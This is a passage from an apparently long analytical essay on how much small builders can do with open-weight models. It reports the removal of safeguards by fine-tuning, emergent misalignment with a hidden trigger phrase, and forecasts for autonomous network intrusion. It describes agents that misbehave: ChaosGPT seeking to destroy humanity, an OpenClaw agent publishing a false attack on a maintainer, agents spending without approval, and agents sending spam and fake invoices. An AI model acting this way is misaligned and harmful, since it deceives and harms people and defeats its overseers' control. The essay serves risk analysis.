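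Open models lag further behind closed ones on private tests, whose questions model developers cannot see, than on public tests. One way to measure the lag is to count the months between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same scores 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, this method gives a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

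The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them for public tests or let some of the test questions slip into the training data. If so, the private figure is more accurate, and the lag on ordinary work could be even longer because the large labs have more paying customers to learn from.

There are also reasons to think the private figure is too high. People who run private tests often use other companies that host the same open model, to avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, and those companies sometimes run the model badly. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that access may have helped closed models reach high scores on it early.

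Both methods count from a model's public release. A lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so the delay between a lab first having an ability and a small builder getting it is longer than any of these figures.

The lag may also have grown since May. In late November, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay GLM-5.5 from that month to 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Small builders cannot make up for such a delay themselves, because a run like Kimi K2.5's costs twelve times a small group's whole budget.

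## Tests of what fine-tuning and scaffolding add to released models

A small builder who can't pay for a training run like Kimi K2.5's can still download the model and try to improve it. Researchers have measured how much this helps on tests of mathematics, puzzles, biology and hacking. Some of the gains are large, but they depend heavily on what the released model could already do.

### Gains without retraining

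*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as fine-tuning it to use a web browser or asking it to think step by step. Different techniques improved scores on different tests, so the researchers converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute the plain model would need to match the enhanced one.

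Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost |
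|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

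Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For Kimi K2.5, 1% would be about $120,000, which a small group can afford. A gain of 5 would give the group the performance of a $60 million training run on the tasks the enhancement helped with.

A builder would gain less from these enhancements today than the estimates by Davidson and colleagues suggest. Most enhancements improve a model at one kind of task, while extra training compute improves it at almost everything. Developers have also since adopted many of these techniques themselves. They now train models to reason step by step and use tools before releasing them, so a builder who downloads one already has those gains and can't add them again. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other people's experiments and don't have much confidence in any single figure.

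### Reasoning from 1,000 examples

In early 2025, outsiders could still add step-by-step reasoning to a released model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 at the November 2026 rental price. They also controlled how long the model reasoned. When it was about to stop too early, their software blocked the stop and added "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its answer.

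| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH500 (easier competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| After fine-tuning, with "Wait" | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek's 32B model, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

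AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Fine-tuning raised the number the model solved from 8 to 15, and "Wait" raised it to 17. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that the method's scores appeared to improve with longer reasoning largely because cutting the reasoning short lowered them. This criticism applies to "Wait" but not to the gain from fine-tuning.

The $20 figure leaves out a lot of help from larger models. Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning for all 59,000 candidate questions, and Anthropic's Claude graded attempts by two Qwen models so that the researchers could remove easy questions. Models trained on 1,000 questions chosen at random, or by a single criterion, did about 30% worse on AIME than the model trained on the selected 1,000. Training on all 59,000 was hardly better than training on the selected set.

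Only 53.6% of the worked answers in the final 1,000 were correct. A model would be unlikely to learn much new mathematics when nearly half its examples are wrong. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) offers a better explanation: the ability to reason was already latent in the model's parameters. On this view, the examples taught the model to use an ability that Alibaba had already paid for. The result on GPQA, which requires more knowledge, fits this explanation, since the fine-tuned model still scored about 14 points below o1-preview.

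### A small company's scaffold

Poetiq, a small start-up, got a large gain on ARC-AGI-2 without changing any parameters. The benchmark is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few before-and-after examples. Poetiq used what ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, calls a refinement loop. The model proposes solutions, and the scaffold checks them against the examples, feeds back the errors and repeats.

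ARC Prize verified that Poetiq's scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The best verified score for a commercial model on its own was 37.6%, so a small company was briefly well ahead of every lab on this test. But the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. Poetiq also ran the scaffold on other models, and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) describes strong results with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss for less than a cent a problem.

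The lead was gone by February 2026, when Imbue (2026), another AI company, reported that Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.1% without a scaffold. Imbue's scaffold raised this to 95.1%, at $8.71 a puzzle. Imbue used the public puzzles, while ARC Prize verifies scores on private ones, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Still, in about three months Google seems to have improved the underlying model by much more than Poetiq's scaffold had.

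Imbue attributes its smaller gain to the lack of room left for improvement. But its scaffold removed a larger share of the model's wrong answers, 59% compared with a third for Poetiq's. So scaffolding can still help a strong model, at least on puzzles like these.

It is much less clear that this kind of scaffold would help with most human work. ARC Prize says current scaffolds of this kind are domain-specific and need both a model that knows the field and a task where success can be checked. Success is easy to check on the puzzles, but someone who wants an agent to run a business or choose a research topic has no similar check. A high score on these puzzles is also weak evidence of general ability, since one of ARC Prize's 2025 prizewinners built a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on the benchmark's first version.

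### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Anyone who has a released model's parameters can cheaply remove the safeguards its developer trained into it, so before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least $1 million worth of chip time, but too little money and skill to train such a model from scratch. This attacker resembles a well-funded small group or a small company, except that the researchers also had OpenAI's own training software.

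They trained one version on biology questions with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles with a command line. They compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

Fine-tuning helped considerably in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The fine-tuned model did better than human experts on one set of written questions but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek-R1.

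Fine-tuning barely helped with hacking. The score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Every model, including o3, scored zero on five simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. The researchers also tried training on a stronger model's solutions and using a scaffold that chose among several possible next steps, but nothing they tried added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them.

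Most of the failures came from weak general skills rather than weak hacking skills. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills before the experiment, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that some specialist training added so little. This is fairly strong evidence that a small group couldn't have turned a model of that generation into AGI by fine-tuning it. If the best training tools available couldn't get the model to stick with a hacking puzzle, they probably couldn't have got it to do most human jobs.

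The study did not test self-improvement, the third kind of risk that OpenAI tracks, because the researchers thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to help much. They may well be right, but self-improvement is the risk that matters most for AGI, so testing it would have made the evidence stronger.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also noted that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, because on most of the biology tests some other open-weight model already scored about as well. But nobody fine-tuned those other models for the comparison, so the study probably underestimates how dangerous the best open models of the time could have become. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each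 one is only slightly better than the last.

The study is also weak evidence about later models, as the hacking results show. Eleven months after gpt-oss came out, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. TechInformed reports that it completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network in one of ten attempts. OpenAI had used five other networks, so the comparison is loose. But the change from total failure to occasional success came from the release of a better model, which a small builder only had to wait for.

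### Harm from small models

Puri instead asked how much hardware existing kinds of harm would take. Using benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the number of parameters needed for an average score of 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Osman's forecast for home computers relies on a similar rate, a halving every three and a half months.

Puri then broke past cases of harm into tasks like writing posts, cloning voices and making images. The cases included an automated disinformation campaign around the Brexit vote and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. Puri measured how much computation the tasks took on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Ten of these chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for every campaign in the study. Common business uses of AI needed more computation than any of the campaigns,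 so a limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop those business uses.

The measurements show that the campaigns are affordable but don't show that they would work. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough. Fraud and propaganda are also far less severe than the catastrophes that worry Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

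### Hostility that nobody asked for

Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a builder can also make a model hostile by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

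When the requests in the training data explained that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, the same answers produced no hostility, so the flawed code alone didn't cause it. A plausible explanation is that secretly sabotaging users fits a malicious character, and training pushed the model towards that character in general. In another version of the experiment, the model was hostile only when the question contained a particular trigger phrase, so tests without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

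The effect also appeared in an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, though in only about 5% of answers. If the training examples averaged 500 tokens, one pass over them would take about 6×10¹⁷ FLOP and cost a little over a dollar in H100 time, so anyone could afford to make this kind of mistake. A frontier lab can run thousands of tests unrelated to the training task after each round of training, but a hobbyist who wants a better coding assistant will probably test only its coding and could miss the effect.

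These models were inconsistent and too weak to do much toward the goals expressed in their outputs. Generating statements that AI should rule people is also very different from pursuing that goal over months. The experiment matters for AGI because a builder who fine-tunes a much more capable model could change its goals without meaning to or noticing.

### When might an open model match the best hackers?

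*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had given the network stronger security than its earlier ones and hadn't deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026) gives each model's results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

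The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the result is a reasonable preview of what an open-weight model could do with its safeguards removed. How long might it be before such a model can do the same?

The answer depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found a similar lag using the newer GLM-5.3.

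The other input is the starting date. GPT-6 Astra existed by 28 September, when the AI Security Institute published a different test of it. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

| Lag | Open model matches GPT-6 Astra ($429 a run) | Open model matches GPT-6.2 Astra ($168 a run) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 7 months | April 2027 | June 2027 |
| 10 months | July 2027 | September 2027 |

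The 32-step attack that Kimi K3 completed is one direct check on these dates. The AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's parameters by 27 July, so the open model was less than four months behind. Each model had only ten attempts, so the difference between Kimi K3's one success and Mythos Preview's three could easily be luck. Open models may be catching up in general ability too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the leaders on 3 December.

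Several findings suggest a longer wait. The institute warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would reproduce the sudden jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Breaking into Zero Energy required another jump after those. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, rated Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models at hacking.

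The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If Moonshot trained the model partly on closed models' answers, it would have had few good hacking examples, because those models refuse many hacking requests. Open models also generally lag by eight to ten months on private tests, and Zero Energy is one. American chip limits may slow the Chinese developers further, and any developer could decide that a model this good at hacking is too dangerous to release.

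Money probably wouldn't be the obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), so even a compressed copy needs about 1,500 GB of memory. Three servers with eight H100s each could hold it, for about $71 an hour. If an open model of that size took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra, one attempt would cost about $1,100, and an individual with $10,000 could afford nine. Paying a hosting company by the token might cost much less. The institute estimated that a long run on its older network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

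Matching GPT-6.2 Astra on this test wouldn't mean being able to break into any company. No security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but none of the "Elite" ones, according to the company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

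### Dangerous without being general

An AI could be very good at breaking into networks and still be far from AGI. Hacking suits current methods unusually well because there is plenty of written material to train on and the agent can check whether it has got in. Some dangerous models, such as the protein-design tools that worry Pilz and colleagues, are hardly general. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that excluding hazardous material from open protein models' training data was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it. The 2027 dates are therefore estimates for one dangerous skill, and an open-weight AGI could come much later.

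If somebody released a model that fell slightly short of AGI, whether a small builder could close the gap would depend on why it fell short. If the missing ability were latent, as reasoning was in the Qwen model, 1,000 good examples and a few hours of chip time might be enough. But $1 million might achieve very little if the model lacked something more basic, as gpt-oss lacked persistence and good judgement on long tasks.

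The developer might not know which of these was true when it released the model, and someone could invent a better scaffold a year later. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a "safety buffer", in which developers put protections in place before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. If the buffer turns out to be too small, the developer can widen it for a closed model but not for an open-weight one.

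## Hobbyist autonomous agents, from ChaosGPT to OpenClaw

Since spring 2023, anyone who can follow installation instructions has been able to download a scaffold, connect it to somebody else's model and leave it running. A few of the resulting agents became famous. The evidence about them is anecdotal, and most accounts rely mainly on the person who set up the agent. But they show what individuals do with a capable model when nobody supervises them, which benchmarks can't measure.

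### The agent loop

According to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company in Edinburgh, put Auto-GPT online on 30 March 2023. Auto-GPT had no model of its own. It sent prompts to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and carried out the commands that came back. Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, goes through one turn of the loop, which works roughly like this:

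1. The user gives the agent a name, a role and some goals.
2. The program writes a prompt containing the goals, a list of commands the agent may use, a summary of what it has done so far, and a request for the next command. On the first turn the summary is just "I was created".
3. The model replies in a fixed format with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan, a sentence for the user and one command.
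4. The program shows the user the command and waits for approval. In "continuous mode" it skips this step.
5. Ordinary code carries out the command, for example by searching the web and saving the text of a page.
6. The program stores the result, updates the summary and returns to step 2.

Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT* describes an agent called Chef-GPT. Its user asked it to invent a recipe for an upcoming event and save the recipe to a file. The agent started by searching for upcoming events. Nobody had told it to, but the model could infer that it needed an event before choosing a recipe.

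The model has no memory between turns, so each prompt has to include everything it needs. Many users stored the agent's history in a specialised database, although Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* remarks that a plain text file works just as well. The setup was fragile because Auto-GPT could read a command only if the model had formatted it correctly. The program therefore included several routines for repairing bad replies, one of which used GPT to fix the formatting.

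BabyAGI is a simpler version of the same idea. Its author, Yohei Nakajima, a partner in a Seattle venture capital firm, told Kahn that he was primarily an investor, not a software developer. He had seen people use ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wanted to automate the entire company. sudoapps explains in *Technical Dive into AutoGPT* that BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks and cycles through three prompts: one to do a task, one to add new tasks based on the result, and one to reorder the list by priority. The program stops when the list is empty. Nakajima's original version only wrote text about its tasks, but other developers soon gave it tools.

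An investor wrote a popular scaffold in his spare time, so writing one is clearly not a serious barrier. It also means that these agents got little of their ability from the scaffold and nearly all of it from GPT-4, whose training run would cost about $43 million at current compute rental prices.

### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, six days after Richards released Auto-GPT, an anonymous programmer posted a video of a modified copy called ChaosGPT. The Quint lists its five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The programmer turned on continuous mode, despite a warning that the agent might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

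ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961. Futurism quotes its plan, which was to write an article about the search results and then work the weapons into its long-term strategy. It started another agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research, but that agent replied that it was only interested in peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming and, when that didn't work, went back to searching Google.

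The agent next concluded that it would need more power before it could get such a bomb. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes its plan to gain that power by manipulating people on Twitter without breaking the law. When Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the agent had posted two tweets to 19 followers. In one, it called human beings destructive and selfish and promised to eliminate them.

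In a second video, ChaosGPT tried to attract more followers so that it could control them. *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* concluded from the video that people had little to fear from easily available AI tools. In *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, Dupré quotes a later post that called humans naive for thinking they could stop ChaosGPT. There is no clear record of when or why it stopped. In *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked whether it was still running and pointed out that such an agent stops when somebody switches off the laptop.

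Sources disagree about which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder says GPT-3.5, while Futurism describes it as an offshoot of a project to make GPT-4 autonomous. Both could be partly right, because Auto-GPT normally used GPT-4 for its main loop and GPT-3.5 for helpers, though users could set it to use GPT-3.5 for everything. Neither model could have done much better, because ChaosGPT could search, read and write files, run code, start other agents and post tweets, and none of these abilities would bring anyone closer to obtaining a hydrogen bomb.

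Small error rates also add up over a long task, and in this loop each turn starts from the results of earlier ones. If any mistake is fatal and p is the chance of getting each step right, the number of steps before the chance of success falls to a half is

steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that is 95% reliable at each step has about a 50% chance of completing 13 steps without a mistake. At the same odds, it could complete 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. A real agent can sometimes recover from a mistake, but only if the model detects it. ChaosGPT's output included a criticism of its own plan on every turn, but never identified tweeting about the Tsar Bomba as a poor way to acquire one.

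ChaosGPT is now of little use as evidence about capability, but it is more useful as evidence about motives. Bostrom's argument about black balls assumes that in a large enough population, a few people will choose destruction. It took less than a week for somebody to give a new and popular tool that goal. The programmer was very probably joking, but the same joke would be dangerous with a capable enough agent.

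### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey's agent had a much larger effect, though mostly because of what other people did with it. In March 2024 Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, set up two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus to talk to each other indefinitely and published the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms. Some of the conversations developed a mock religion around Goatse, a notorious obscene image from the early internet. Ayrey liked these and used another copy of Claude to help him write a paper about AI-generated religions.

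He then fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the paper and about 500 of the strangest conversations. If the conversations averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 2×10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than $5 of H100 time. The resulting bot, Truth Terminal, started posting on X on 17 June 2024. Ayrey must have started with a model older than Llama 3.1, the one usually named, because Meta didn't release Llama 3.1 until late July. He may have switched to it later.

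The bot had only a few dozen followers at first. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen chatted with it and gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, which went into a wallet that Ayrey controlled. On 10 October a stranger created a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, and someone told the bot about it. Truth Terminal endorsed it within hours. The Information reports that the coin's value passed $500 million in ten days, and it later exceeded $1 billion.

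Those figures are the token's price multiplied by the number of tokens, so they don't mean that anyone had earned that much. The Information says the bot promoted the token without any prompting from Ayrey, but twelve minutes before the endorsement, he had asked the bot whether it endorsed the token and would buy any. He didn't tell it what to answer.

Ayrey also selected the training conversations and co-wrote the paper that gave the bot its cause. Nous Research, a company that develops open models, says a person had to copy and post Truth Terminal's output by hand. Other accounts say the model issued its own posting commands through a simulated terminal, so the arrangement may have varied. Anyone who posts a model's output by hand can leave out anything dull or nonsensical. Readers saw a witty character with a consistent obsession but couldn't tell how much of the consistency came from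 Ayrey.

Truth Terminal is therefore decent evidence that a hobbyist's bot can move a lot of other people's money, at least in a market driven by jokes and celebrity attention, but it does little to show that the bot could have done so by itself.

### TEE_HEE

Nous Research and several collaborators tried to solve this problem with another bot, TEE_HEE, in late 2024. They wanted to prove that no human was writing its posts. The name refers to a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter while a program is running.

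The program inside the sealed area logged in to an email account the developers had given it and changed the password to one it had generated. It did the same with the bot's Twitter account, then removed any linked phone number, disconnected other apps and ended every other session. From then on, only the program could post, which it did every 30 minutes. The chip also produced a signed certificate identifying the exact code it was running, so outsiders could compare that code with the published version.

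The proof had gaps, most of which Nous Research acknowledges. The language model ran elsewhere, on a commercial service called OpenRouter, and everyone had to trust OpenRouter to pass on the model's real answers. The developers could switch off the machine at any time, and the program released the passwords to them after seven days. They had also written the software that controlled what the model saw. TEE_HEE could show that nobody was typing the posts, but not where the ideas came from or whether the agent was good at anything.

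None of the later agents that made headlines seems to have offered even this much proof.

### OpenClaw and MJ Rathbun

OpenClaw is a free scaffold that the programmer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own machine and works with whichever model the user picks. Its loop is much like Auto-GPT's, but the agent can schedule reminders that restart it when nobody is there. It keeps its memory in text files, including SOUL.md, which describes its personality and which the agent is allowed to edit. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how a new agent starts out generic and a week later has an email account, a browser, a social media presence and opinions about its own identity.

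In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him saying that AI tools had brought a surge of poor contributions, so matplotlib now required a human who understood each change. According to Willison (2026), the maintainers had labelled the issue that the agent worked on as suitable for beginners.

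The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. It had looked up information about Shambaugh, and in the post it accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Some of the post was false. The agent later published an apology.

Shambaugh investigated the agent in several posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's activity log showed that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. Hardly any human could keep that up, so software was almost certainly doing most of the work. But the operator could still have sent a single message telling the agent to retaliate.

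About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and denied directing it. The Shamblog reproduces the operator's account, which describes the agent, MJ Rathbun, as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to set its own reminders, keep a blog and answer comments. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, then left it running for six more days.

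The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator didn't know whether a person or the agent had written some of the more combative lines.

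Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it while pretending to be an AI. The speed, style and factual mistakes all suggest that a machine wrote it. The operator's testimony deserves less weight, because it is anonymous and anyone in that position would want to blame the software. One of Shambaugh's readers suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally, which is also hard to rule out.

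Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive soon afterwards. Nobody suffered serious harm. But if the operator's account is roughly true, the incident is a small, real example of an agent pursuing an aim that its builder hadn't intended and was paying too little attention to notice.

The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This makes such agents harder for AI companies to catch. Each company could still have refused service, but a hobbyist running an open-weight model at home wouldn't depend on any of them.

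### Careless spending

In 2023 Kahn quoted the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought the most immediate risk of such agents was that they would accidentally run up large bills. One did so in May 2026, after its operator asked it to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise running internet infrastructure. According to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), the agent rented five large Amazon servers, without a spending limit or anyone's approval, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The bill after 24 hours was $6,531. Amazon reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations.

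For an individual with $10,000, that is two thirds of the budget in a day. It also shows that an agent can get a fair amount of hardware once someone gives it an account with a payment card.

### Agents that are supposed to pay for themselves

Some developers also want agents to fund themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines the goal as an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human involvement. Such an agent would earn enough to pay for its computing and rent new machines, so that losing any one machine wouldn't stop it.

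This would matter for small builders because their own budgets would no longer limit them. Suppose an agent earned $1.10 for every dollar it spent each day and put all the revenue into running more copies of itself. Its budget would double about every seven days, and $10,000 would grow to $1 million in about 48 days. In practice, the copies would soon run out of customers. An agent that earns less than it spends shuts down when its money runs out, unless somebody keeps paying.

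In 2024 Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team built Spore.fun, where agents had to make money and reproduce or face extinction. In February 2026 Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source agent with a similar rule: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of the agents were already running and that they had used up $1,000 server credits within minutes. Such fast spending isn't evidence that the agents could earn money, and Wen's own project supplies the servers they pay for.

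Some reports are written in an agent's voice. The narrator of *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article in Tiphis, is an agent called Fortune Cat, which has supposedly been paying for its own computing on Wen's servers for more than 230 hours. Readers can't check whether it earned the money, whether its owner topped up the account, or whether an agent wrote the article.

The largest trial of the idea so far is iLands, a platform where people create agents that look for paid work online. In September 2026 the agents began emailing strangers in large numbers. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who studies AI consciousness, said he had received about 40 messages in a week, most asking for money in some way (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). Other agents offered to fact-check an article for $20 or describe what was visible on street-view maps. One sent a news tip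 headed "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying".

iLands' founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised and said the company had found no instruction from the platform or from any human behind the emails to Sebo. The users had created the agents, however, and the platform had told them they needed money.

Tang also published figures, which Smith (2026) reproduced in a post. The platform had more than 27,000 agents, which used an average of 230 credits each per day. A thousand credits cost about a dollar, so the average agent cost about 23 cents a day and all of them together cost about $6,200 a day. Only 173 agents had run out of credits.

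The low number of bankruptcies is very weak evidence that the agents could support themselves. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 credits, which at 230 a day last between 13 and 43 days without any income, and Tang said the company was also covering much of the computing cost.

At least one agent did make a sale. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026), a podcast host describes paying $5 for an article about what it costs to be an agent, and $3 more for an extended version. If the agent received all $8, it could keep running for about 35 days at the platform's average rate. But Bronsdon had become interested because of a post about these agents that more than a million people had seen, and agents can sell articles about being an agent only while the subject is new.

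### A fairer test

A company called Bottleneck Labs tested the same idea under conditions it chose in advance and published the failures. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, it gave an agent a computer, $350 and a working iPhone app with 61 users, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The company put the total loss at $447. The agent had made some good changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

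The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports worse results. The agents sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many that its email providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a forum and emailed them. Muse put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours.

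Running the seven models cost about $2,800, or $133 a day for each agent. An agent like this would have to earn that much every day to keep running. The iLands agents had to earn only 23 cents a day, but they can do very little on that budget. According to one agent, a short reply costs about ten credits, so the average daily budget pays for about 23 short replies.

Few people could build a business from nothing in three days with $300. A project called Running Unattended gives its agent $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. A human set up the accounts, because an AI can't legally open a bank account, and the agent does the rest in scheduled sessions. By the end of the second day, it had sold nothing. According to its log, a similar project was still reporting no revenue after about 200 days. Both projects were trying to sell guides and kits for running agents.

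For now, an agent on a small budget needs someone to pay its bills. This is good for safety, although an agent could also fund itself by fraud, using fake invoices like these. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, which someone willing to break the law wouldn't have done.

### The loop stayed the same and the models improved

| Agent | Model | What people did | Result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
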